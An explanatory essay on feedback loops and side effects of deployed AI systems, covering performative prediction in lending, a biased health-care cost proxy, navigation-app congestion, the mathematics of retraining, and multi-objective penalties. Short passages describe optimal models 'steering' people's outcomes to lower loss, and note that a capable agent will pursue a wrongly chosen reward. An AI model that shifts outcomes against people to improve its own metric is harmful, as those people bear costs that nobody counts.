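# Modelling the Feedback Loops and Side Effects of Deployed AI Systems

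## What a deployed system changes and what its metric leaves out

People use a deployed AI system to make real decisions, such as which applicants get a loan, which patients get extra care, or which road a driver takes. Some effects of these decisions return to the system as new data, while others never do and fall on people whose losses its operators don't count. Economists, engineers and machine-learning researchers have all tried to represent and predict such effects, often under different names. An example from banking introduces most of the vocabulary.

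A bank uses a model to estimate how likely each applicant is to default (stop repaying). Applicants with a bad score still get a loan, but at a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the payments harder to meet, so more of these borrowers default than would have at the ordinary rate. The bank then sees that borrowers with bad scores defaulted more often and concludes that the score works. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified version of this example to introduce performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it predicts.

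The bank's *metric*, the number it wants the system to raise or lower, is prediction error. The score does well on this metric partly because it caused some of the defaults it forecast. If the bank retrains the model on last year's loans, the extra defaults go into the data, similar applicants get a worse score, and their rate goes up again. This is a *feedback loop*, a chain of effects by which a system's output changes its own later inputs. The bank's loop is *reinforcing* because it amplifies a change. A *balancing* loop, which damps a change, could arise if the bank responded to a bad score on a credit card by demanding larger minimum monthly payments. Borrowers would pay down their debt faster, and in time they might default less, which would improve the next score.

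*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) tested whether higher interest rates cause more defaults, a link that writers who use the lending example tend to take for granted. The study covered 144,000 holders of a Mexican credit card for people with little or no credit history. For 26 months from March 2007, the bank charged randomly chosen groups annual rates of 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent and asked for minimum monthly payments of either 5 or 10 percent. Cutting the rate from 45 to 15 percent lowered default by 2.5 percentage points from a base of 19 percent, a reduction of about an eighth. The rate had no effect on default among the newest borrowers, the ones a bank knows least about. Losing a job increased default about seven times as much as the 30-point difference in rates did.

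Higher rates therefore do raise default, but only modestly. The trial also covers only the step from rate to default, since nobody fed the results back into a score. Still, a lender who sees one group default at 20 percent and another at 10 would be wrong to attribute most of that gap to its own pricing, at least on cards like this one. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that a lost peso raises default by roughly the same amount whether the borrower loses it to interest, a higher minimum payment or unemployment. The feedback loop would presumably be stronger for larger loans such as mortgages, where the same difference in rates takes far more pesos from the borrower.

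The Mexican trial also shows why *delay*, the time between a change and its effect, causes problems. Doubling the minimum payment raised default by 0.8 points during the experiment. Afterwards, when everyone had the same minimum payment again, default was 1 point lower among those who had faced the higher one, possibly because they owed less. A bank would have concluded that larger payments increase default if it had retrained its model at month 26, but that they reduce default if it had waited a few years.

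A *side effect* is a change that a system causes but its metric does not count. For example, a borrower who defaults can lose access to formal credit elsewhere, which does not increase the bank's prediction error. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no part in the decision. If the borrower also falls behind on the rent, the landlord's loss is an externality because the landlord never agreed to the loan. That loss is also a side effect as long as the bank leaves it out of the metric.

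How much of this anyone can see depends on the *system boundary*, the line between what a model represents and what it leaves out. The bank's modellers included the applicant's income and history but left out the interest rate the bank charges, so their model can explain a default only by facts about the applicant. If the model included the rate, it could explain the same default partly by what the bank did. Meadows (2015), in *Thinking in Systems*, argues that such boundaries exist in words and in people's heads and rarely in the world. Her own diagram of a car dealership shows the cars arriving from a cloud, which marks where she stopped drawing, as every modeller has to somewhere.

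### A poor stand-in for the goal

A system of this kind can go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. Its metric may be a poor proxy for what the institution wants, or the metric may be sound but deployment changes the world it describes.

The best-known case of a bad stand-in comes from American health care. Health systems there run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose who gets them. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, outputs and objective of one widely used algorithm, which outsiders can rarely do. They compared its risk scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th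 percentile of risk qualified automatically, and a doctor decided for those between the 55th and 97th.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients, and their diabetes and blood pressure were also worse. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the next year's medical costs, and hospitals used the prediction as a measure of need. It predicted cost well. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But a Black patient generated $1,801 less spending a year than a White patient with the same number of illnesses. The study attributes this gap to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. Because of the gap, even an accurate prediction of cost was a biased measure of need, and making the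 prediction more accurate would not have helped.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the damage in two ways. First they simulated replacing White patients just above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Most retellings quote this simulated figure, which uses a count of chronic conditions to measure need. The team then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted chronic conditions. However, the group selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for only 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the group selected by the cost model.

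Doctors corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in records of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced bias by 86 percent, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84 percent. The case is now a standard example, and Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, calls the use of cost a flawed design choice. The choice was flawed, but Obermeyer and colleagues judge it less harshly because the programme aimed partly to save money and most of the industry also predicted cost.

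None of this requires a feedback loop. The gap between cost and need existed before the software, and anyone with the hospital's records who thought to compare scores with illness could have found it before deployment.

### A sound metric and a changed world

The bank has the other kind of problem. It cares about default and counts defaults correctly, but its old records describe borrowers who paid the old rates, so it cannot learn what the new rates do by checking against those records.

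In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. People now quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The usual explanation is that people game the measure. For example, applicants who learn that a credit model gives higher scores to people with several credit lines will open several, without becoming any more able to repay.

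The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, holds that nobody can predict the effect of a new policy from historical relationships alone, because those relationships reflect how people behaved under the old policy, and people will adjust to the new one. For example, a lender that has only ever charged 10 percent interest has no data on how its customers would behave at 40 percent.

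A deployed system can cause problems even when nobody games it. Drivers ask a navigation app for a quick route and take it, for example, and minimising travel time is a reasonable goal. But the app gives similar advice to everyone else, so the routes it recommends can become congested.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome, using routes requested from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. They raised the share of drivers who follow an app from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten, while the remaining drivers took roughly the fastest route, with some random error. At full adoption in heavy traffic, drivers collectively used up to 14 percent fewer stretches of road than with no app. Carbon dioxide emissions fell at first as adoption rose, but then the cities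 diverged. In Rome, emissions under Bing Maps climbed to 9.1 percent above the level with no app. In Milan, emissions under Google Maps and TomTom kept falling, and were 19 to 22 percent lower at full adoption. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel into account, showed much the same trends as the other services, so giving each driver a greener route did not determine the effect on emissions when all drivers followed the app.

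The simulation leaves out the half of the loop in which traffic changes the advice. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the advice reflected typical traffic, not the jams that the simulated drivers caused. Live data might spread drivers out again, which would be a balancing loop. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) studied that case mathematically in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, using a single origin and destination, with some drivers following live recommendations and the rest keeping to fixed preferences. They prove that the traffic always settles into an equilibrium, but depending on how many drivers use the app, it can be one where only part of the traffic gets through and the rest piles up at the origin. Both results come from models, not measurements of a real city.

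App-directed traffic harms residents of side streets in ways that travel time does not measure, and those residents have no say in which routes drivers take. The authorities in Newtown studied the traffic for about a year and then made a small street called Hall Lane one-way to keep app-directed cars out, according to Communications of the ACM.

### Where a loop comes back

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the decision process they affect. A person arrives from the population with characteristics that the institution cannot observe directly. The institution records some features of that person, a model uses them to make a prediction, and the prediction leads to a decision. Later an outcome appears and may be added to the training data. A decision can affect five points in this process.

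| Loop | What the decision changes | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, they stop using it, and new training data come from native speakers |
| Individual | The person | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
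| ML model | The data that train the next model | An employer learns how good candidates are only if it hires them |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default likelier |

All five loops can run at once, and in lending they probably do. Distinguishing them is useful mainly because a remedy for one can leave the others running. A bank that charged every borrower the same rate would shut off the outcome loop in the last row. But it would still see repayments only from the people it lent to, so the loop through the training data would continue.

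Pagan and colleagues also warn against assuming that reinforcing loops are harmful and balancing loops are safe. They care more about where a loop ends up. In their simulation of a sampling loop, a platform starts with two groups of about 500 users, one less interested than the other in the item it recommends. Users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers tend to resemble the users who remain. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group has shrunk from 504 people to 89 and stays at about that size, so the system is stable even though it has lost most of that group.

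A balancing loop can mislead by making useful predictions turn out wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that flags patients who are likely to be readmitted. The flag triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so the predicted readmission doesn't happen. If engineers naively retrained the model on those records, it could learn that such patients are low-risk, and the follow-up would stop.

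The classification covers only effects that feed back into the decision process. The cars on Hall Lane may never affect that process, so even a complete set of feedback loops can miss an externality.

### Predicting an effect and showing its cause

There are six kinds of evidence about these effects. Mathematical theory shows what must follow from stated assumptions. Researchers build models with experts to try to include the right factors, and they use simulations to let many decisions interact over time. Randomised trials compare people who got the system with people who, by chance, did not. Observational studies examine systems already in use, without assigning people at random. Official inquiries reconstruct what happened, usually after harm has occurred, and some can demand documents that researchers never see.

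Each of these methods can be judged on whether it could have predicted the effect before deployment and whether it could have shown that the system was the cause. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. The Mexican credit card trial shows that expert predictions can be well off. Regulators at Mexico's central bank predicted that the 30-point rate cut would lower default by 8.6 points on average, and experts on a forecasting platform predicted 5 points. The trial found a reduction of 2.5 points.

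## The mathematics of predictions that change their own target

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the result. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) begins its account of the field with this argument and the answer Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, between 0 and 1, and some voters react to it. If a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has read it. This is because a graph of the result against the forecast is a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal.

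So a forecast can account for its own effect. But the 1954 argument gives no method for finding such a forecast and no reason to think it would be a good one to publish. It also covers only a single public number, whereas a bank's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant. Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea to such models.

### Stable and optimal models

θ denotes a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D assigns to each θ the data D(θ) that would appear after someone deployed that model. For a bank, D(θ) would describe who applies for loans, what their records look like and who repays. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on one data point z.

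Ordinary training minimises the average loss on a fixed data set. Here the data depend on the model, so Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z from D(θ)

A model's parameters affect both its loss on given data and the data itself. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. A model is *performatively stable* if, once it is deployed, no other model fits the resulting data better.

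An institution can check stability by deploying a model, collecting new data, retraining, and seeing whether it gets the same model. It can't check optimality this way, because its data usually contain no information about how other models would have performed if deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

Many institutions already use *repeated retraining*. They deploy a model, fit a new one to the data that follow, deploy that, and repeat. Each new model θₜ₊₁ is the one with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ). If this process converges, it converges to a stable model.

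### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model has one parameter, θ, and predicts that every borrower will miss θ payments. A higher prediction leads to harsher terms, which lead to more missed payments, so borrowers miss 1 + 0.5θ payments on average. The loss is (θ − outcome)² + 0.2 × outcome, which is the squared prediction error plus 0.2 for each missed payment. Random variation between borrowers adds the same amount to every total below, so we can leave it out.

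Suppose the lender starts with θ = 1. Borrowers then miss 1.5 payments on average, so retraining gives θ = 1.5. That raises the average to 1.75, the next retraining raises it to 1.875, and the sequence approaches 2. At θ = 2 the prediction equals the average, so retraining changes nothing.

The charge for missed payments had no effect on any of this. The outcomes in an existing data set are fixed, so 0.2 × outcome is the same for every candidate model and cannot change which one has the lowest loss. To find the optimum, the lender has to substitute the response into the loss. The performative risk is then (0.5θ − 1)² + 0.2 + 0.1θ, which is lowest at θ = 1.8.

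| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2 | 1.8 |
| Average missed payments after deployment | 2 | 1.9 |
| Squared prediction error | 0 | 0.01 |
| Charge for missed payments | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Total cost after deployment | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Total cost on the stable model's data | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The optimal model predicts worse but has a lower overall loss because of *steering*, which means lowering the loss by changing people or outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any change in performative risk into a learning part, measured on the existing data, and a steering part, which is the rest. Moving from 2 to the optimal 1.8 makes the learning part worse by 0.04 and the steering part better by 0.05. Most lenders would test the two models on their old records and so reject the optimal one.

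### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β

The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data can change when the model changes by one unit. The change in the data is measured by how far the data points would have to move, on average, to turn one data set into the other. The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature the loss has as the parameters change, so when γ is large, the loss rises steeply around a well-defined minimum. The *smoothness* β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit.

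The data's sensitivity to the model, ε, must be less than the ratio of the loss's curvature, γ, to its smoothness, β. A one-unit change in the model moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. For a loss with curvature γ, that shifts the minimum by at most βε/γ. If this number is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before.

For the lender, γ and β are both 2, so the ratio is 1, and ε is 0.5. The distance to the stable model halves each round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. If the response were 1.2 instead of 0.5, retraining from θ = 1 would give 2.2, then 3.64, then 5.37, and θ would keep growing.

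Balancing loops can fail in the same way, because the condition depends on the size of the response and not on its direction. If the average outcome were 1 − 1.2θ, retraining from θ = 0.5 would give 0.4, 0.52 and 0.376, and the swings would keep growing.

A rough calculation from the Mexican credit card trial makes a runaway spiral through interest rates look unlikely on that card. Default changed by about 1 point for every 12 points of interest. For the response to exceed 1 and start such a spiral, a bank would have to raise the rate by more than 12 points for each extra point of predicted default. If it raised the rate by one point for each extra point, the response would be about 0.08. The calculation assumes that the effect is proportional and that pricing is the only feedback loop.

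Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold. If the loss has no curvature, for example, retraining can jump between two extremes forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

### Past the threshold

When the response is 1.2, simple algebra still gives a stable prediction of −5, although a number of missed payments can't be negative. Finding a stable prediction is much harder for models with many interacting parameters. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just past the threshold, computing even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in a general game. Computer scientists doubt that any fast general method exists for finding one.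 The result holds even in the simple case of squared error and data that shift linearly with the model's parameters.

Two other 2026 papers avoid the obstacle by accepting a different kind of answer. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that the average outcome equals a *stable signal*, which doesn't depend on the model, plus a multiple of the prediction. The lender's example has this form. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, δ × θ², which divides each retrained prediction by 1 + δ. Retraining converges if 1 + δ is larger than the response. With a response of 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the lender's predictions settle at 3.33.

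At that prediction, however, borrowers miss 5 payments on average, so the model has converged on a badly wrong number. The penalty does preserve the ranking. If every video's watch time depends 90 percent on how prominently a platform displays it and 10 percent on quality, the platform's predictions eventually line up with quality, but the initial error shrinks by only a tenth per round, so it takes 22 rounds to fall by 90 percent. A correct ranking may be good enough for a platform that only sorts videos, but a lender that sets prices needs the predicted values themselves to be right.

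The ranking is also reliable only if everyone responds equally. Suppose two borrowers have the same stable signal of 1, but one has a response of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Without a penalty, their stable predictions are 1.25 and 5. The model would be accurate for both, and nearly all of the difference between them would come from the feedback loop.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) make no assumption about how people respond. They use *no-regret* algorithms, which update a model round by round so that its average loss ends up no worse than the best single model's in hindsight. Many standard methods have this property, including common forms of gradient descent. After T rounds, the institution keeps all T models and picks one at random for each case. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable, up to an error that shrinks towards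 zero as T grows.

The result covers cases in which no stable model exists. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most one half and 0 whenever it is higher. If the model is retrained only on the latest data, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If it is retrained on all the data collected so far, its predictions approach one half, which happens to be the optimum here.

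Jumps like this matter in practice because institutions use cutoffs to make decisions. Farina and Perdomo's example is a school system that gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a line. Two nearly identical students on either side of the line get different treatment, so a tiny change in the model can have a large effect on the data. The mixture theorem still applies to such a system, unlike the original convergence theorem, but a school or bank might struggle to explain to people why it chose the model used to judge them by lottery.

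### Why a stable model can be a bad one

If the lender's charge per missed payment rises from 0.2 to 2, the optimum moves to θ = 0, where borrowers miss one payment on average and the cost is 3. Retraining ends at θ = 2 whatever the charge, and the cost there is now 4.

Choosing a model only for low prediction error can favour one that changes outcomes, even though the metric doesn't directly reward this. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin-flip example, adapted here to students taking an exam. Without a model, 60 percent of one group would pass and 40 percent of another. Teachers react to predictions, so each percentage point by which a prediction differs from 50 percent moves the pass rate a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable model predicts 63.3 and 36.7 percent, and is exactly right. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 70 and 30 percent, and the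 actual rates become 65 and 35. Its predictions are too extreme, but results further from 50 percent are easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. The weaker group's pass rate is 35 percent under this model, compared with 36.7 percent under the stable model and 40 percent with no model.

An optimal model can be worse for people than a stable one because performative risk includes only what the loss function measures. If the loss function leaves out a side effect, better optimisation will not correct the omission.

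Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Weak responses and strongly curved losses therefore keep the two close together. But the bound can be very loose. If the lender's predictions and outcomes all lie between 0 and 4, L is 8.2 and the bound is 4.1, which is wider than the whole range, while the true distance is 0.2.

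At the other extreme, Farina and Perdomo cite constructed cases in which the stable solution has the highest performative risk of any solution. They consider it an open question when stability also brings low risk. I think this is the most important gap in the theory, because stability is what institutions can actually reach.

How much an institution could gain by steering the people it predicts depends on its power over them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define *performative power* as the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data by changing its algorithm. For example, a navigation app with millions of users can change traffic, whereas one with a handful of users can only predict it. Under suitable conditions, performative power limits how far the optimal model's risk can fall below that of a model trained on current data.

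### Finding the distribution map

To find the optimum or predict a new model's effect, the lender needs to know D(θ) for models it has never deployed. It usually has records from only one model, and these become less reliable the more the new model differs from it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) calculate this effect in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If outcomes respond in proportion to predictions and the loss is squared error, the loss of the best fit to the old data rises by the square of the constant of proportionality times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions.

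The proposed remedy is to record every prediction along with the person's features and outcome, then train a second model that uses the prediction as an input. The lender could use this second model to estimate what would happen to an applicant who received a different prediction.

Recording predictions alongside outcomes isn't enough to determine how the predictions affect the outcomes. Suppose each applicant has one feature, x, the lender always predicts exactly x, and outcomes average 1.5x. The average outcome might be x plus half the prediction, 1.5x regardless of the prediction, or 1.5 times the prediction regardless of x. All three explanations fit the records perfectly, but if a new model predicted 0 for everybody, they would imply average outcomes of x, 1.5x and 0 respectively. More data of the same kind would never show which explanation is right, because applicants with the same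 x always receive the same prediction.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect can be recovered in three situations:

- The lender adds randomness to its predictions, perhaps for privacy or fairness, so that similar applicants receive different ones.
- Predictions come in steps, such as risk bands, while the direct effect of the features is continuous. A jump in outcomes at the edge of a band must then come from the prediction.
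- The deployed model is more complicated than the true link between features and outcomes. If its predictions have bumps that the features cannot explain, and outcomes have the same bumps, the predictions caused them.

Randomisation is the most trustworthy of these, because the lender controls it and knows that it happened. The argument from complexity requires the lender to assume how simple the true link is. Risk bands are common, but the cutoffs that make them useful here also break the smoothness that the convergence theorem requires. The lottery between models that Farina and Perdomo propose would also supply some randomness wherever the models disagree.

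These results assume that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it is about, and that features do not change. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave spillovers between people to future work. Their proof also does not cover applicants who change their features, for example by opening new credit lines to improve a score.

#### Learning from deployments

An institution can also learn the map by changing the model and observing the outcomes. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough in the linear case. The lender's predictions went from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, so the first change was 0.5 and the second was 0.25. Dividing the second change by the first gives the response, 0.5. The lender can then calculate the stable prediction of 2 without waiting for retraining to reach it, or calculate the optimum of 1.8.

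This shortcut can easily give the wrong answer. If a mild recession had added 0.1 missed payments in the second round, the prediction would have been 1.85, and the lender would have estimated a response of 0.7 and a stable prediction of 2.67. The true stable prediction would have risen only to 2.2.

If the response is not a straight line, the institution has to explore more widely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that use each deployment to rule out some other models without trying them. The institution can calculate how well another model would have done on the data from one deployment, and the sensitivity ε limits how much the data could change if that model were deployed instead. The number of deployments needed still grows quickly with the number of parameters, and each one is an experiment on real borrowers. When data are scarce, a simple but somewhat wrong formula for the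 map can work better than this search.

#### Deriving the response from incentives

The third approach is to work out how people ought to respond. In *strategic classification*, each person knows the model and changes their features as long as they gain more from the better prediction than they lose by making the change. Perdomo and colleagues simulated such applicants with a public credit-scoring data set. Applicants could change features such as their number of open credit lines, but not their age, and each change carried a penalty that rose with the square of its size. The changes improved their scores without affecting their chance of default.

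The main difference between the two approaches, according to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), is that performative prediction assumes that the data respond smoothly, while strategic models start from what people want. Starting from wants gives a complete distribution map before deployment, but the map is only as accurate as its assumptions about people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review work showing that perfectly rational applicants produce sharp jumps that often don't match real behaviour. If even a small share of people don't respond strategically, a stable model may not exist. The supposedly optimal rule, which guards against the cleverest applicants, places a very heavy burden on everyone who wants to be accepted. Adding some noise to the modelled responses makes the conclusions less fragile.

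In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider strategic changes by customers harder to fix than the effect of a bank's interest rates, which the bank could include as an input to its model.

### Memory and outside causes

In the original framework, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. The Mexican trial contradicts this, because the effect of the higher minimum payment reversed once everyone's terms were the same again.

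Earlier work on environments with memory assumed that each round's data are a blend of the previous round's data and what the current model would eventually produce. This captures a slow response but not the Mexican result, because once two groups face the same terms, a blend can shrink the difference between them but never reverse it. Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend on the whole history of models in any way. A no-regret algorithm still produces a sequence of models that no fixed model would have beaten on the data that occurred. This does not guarantee that the lender did at least as well as it would have by using one fixed model all along, because that model would have produced different data.

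Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat each round's data as a mixture, with a share α from an outside source and the rest from the response to the model. The outside share weakens the feedback, so the convergence condition relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest outside share in any round. The lender with a response of 1.2 would meet this condition if more than a sixth of its data were always beyond its influence.

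When the outside world changes, the stable model moves too. Lee and Zrnic show that the extra loss from retraining, compared with always having the current stable model, grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining on recent data therefore works well if the outside world changes slowly and badly if it changes suddenly.

Hardt applies similar reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If 10 percent of each round's training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the error shrinks by 10 percent per round. If developers instead keep all the old data and add to the pool in the same proportions, the error shrinks far more slowly, and halving it eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already been run. Both results assume that each model reproduces its training data perfectly. Real models train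 on finite samples and can lose rare material each time, which is the main worry in earlier work on *model collapse*. Hardt's results therefore show that fresh data counteracts the loop, but not how much fresh data a developer would need.

### Where institutions depart from the theory

Hardt assumes that deployment can change how often each kind of case appears but never eliminates any kind. A bank that rejects all applicants below some score breaks this assumption, because those applicants disappear from its data. Retraining can then settle on a model that stays wrong about them indefinitely.

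Several institutions often make predictions about the same people. An applicant's debts depend on every bank that lends to them, so one bank's data depend on its rivals' models. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier condition for this case, which requires the squares of the banks' βε/γ values to sum to less than 1. Four banks with values of 0.5 each fail this condition, although any one of them would converge alone. The mixture result doesn't need this condition, but it requires every bank to use a no-regret algorithm.

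Convergence proofs also tend to assume far more data than anyone has. In Perdomo and colleagues' original analysis, the sample size needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of features. Farina and Perdomo reduce this to a realistic size for their mixtures.

The constants in the theorems are hard to measure. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, object that the usual assumptions about gradients and convexity may not hold in real applications, and that most tests use linear examples, where those assumptions are easy to satisfy. They measure sensitivity by how much a model's errors differ between the data from two deployments, which an institution can calculate from its records. Their method converges if this sensitivity times C is below 1, where C is a setting that controls how closely the model fits the data. An engineer can always choose a small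 enough C, but the model then fits the data less closely. The theorem also requires the bound on sensitivity to hold for every pair of models, while the records cover only deployed models.

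## Adding objectives, constraints and penalties for side effects

If designers know about a side effect, they can include it in the objective. The lender in the worked example did this by adding 0.2 to its prediction error for each missed payment. Its loss was a *weighted sum*, in which the designer multiplies each goal by a number that expresses its importance and adds up the results. Designers can instead impose a *hard constraint*, a minimum that every policy must meet, or they can keep the goals separate and let people choose among the best compromises. A bank that cares about its borrowers has the same options, as does a regulator that wants trading software to serve public goals as well as profit.

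Suppose a bank scores three lending policies from 0 to 10 on profit and on the welfare of its borrowers.

| Policy | Profit | Borrower welfare | Total, 70% weight on profit | Total, equal weights | Total, 30% weight on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rates | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Medium rates | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Low rates | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

All three policies are *Pareto-efficient*, which means no other policy on the list is at least as good on both goals and better on one. But no choice of weights selects medium rates. The totals for high and low rates always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, while medium rates always get 4.

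Weighted sums could still work if only averages matter. The bank wouldn't need medium rates, because charging a random half of its borrowers high rates and the other half low rates would average 5 on both goals. But half the borrowers would then have a welfare score of 0, and the bank would have to explain to them why it had set their terms at random.

A constraint can select the compromise. If the bank maximises profit subject to a welfare score of at least 4, it chooses medium rates. But the result is sensitive to the cutoff, since raising the minimum from 4 to 5 leaves only low rates and eliminates the profit. Welfare above the minimum also doesn't count, so the bank would have no reason to prefer a policy with a welfare score of 9 to an equally profitable one with a score of 4.

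Constraints suit cases where the law or a professional standard already sets a cutoff. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) give the example of a company that uses AI to choose job candidates. American guidelines flag possible bias if one group's hiring rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The company can treat this rule as a constraint and choose the highest-scoring set of candidates that meets it.

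The remaining option is to compute the set of efficient policies and show it to a manager, a regulator or the public, so they can see what each compromise would sacrifice before committing to one. This works better for a lending policy that a board reviews once a year than for thousands of daily decisions. It also works better with few goals. A policy that is better than all others on a single goal is efficient however badly it does on the rest, so with ten goals nearly every policy may be efficient.

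None of these methods removes the need for value judgements. Peter Eckersley argued in 2018, using impossibility results about voting and social choice, that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. Großmann (2026) cites this argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* and accepts that useful systems can work with conflicting goals, but holds that somebody must keep deciding between them.

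### Whether one number is enough

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is normally *scalar*, a single number at each step. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward Is Enough* that maximising such a reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. In their view, one number can also represent a weighted combination of several goals or a preference for avoiding risk.

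*Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replied that weighted sums miss some efficient compromises and require designers to fix the trade-off before they see what behaviour it produces. The paper favours agents that keep a separate reward for each goal. Such an agent could adjust if users later changed their minds about the trade-off, without relearning everything from a new combined reward.

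The table of lending policies only partly supports this reply. The bank can use a single number to select medium rates, as long as that number isn't a weighted sum. If the bank ranks each policy by the lower of its two scores, high and low rates get 0 and medium rates get 4.

The harder problem is that reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. Suppose a policy scores 10 on profit and 0 on welfare in one year, then 0 and 10 in the next. Over two years it scores 10 on each goal, so the lower total is 10. But an agent that received the lower score as its reward each year would get 0 twice and learn to avoid the policy. The designer could fix this by having the agent track both totals and giving it the lower one as a reward only at the end, but delayed rewards usually make learning harder.

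A scalar reward can therefore represent more than a weighted sum can, and the dispute is partly about practice. Silver and colleagues ask what could produce intelligence in principle. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument about safety, because a designer who has to choose the reward in advance may choose the wrong one, and a capable agent will then pursue it.

### Putting a price on harm to outsiders

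Economists have long proposed correcting externalities with prices. Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to others, and a carbon tax works this way. Nokhiz and colleagues build the same idea into the objective of a computer system. The system chooses the decision x with the lowest value of

private cost(x) + γ × harms to outsiders(x) − δ × benefits to outsiders(x)

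The positive weights γ and δ convert harms and benefits into the same units as the private cost. If a bank measured harm in money and set γ to 1, a dollar of a landlord's lost rent would count as much as a dollar of the bank's own losses.

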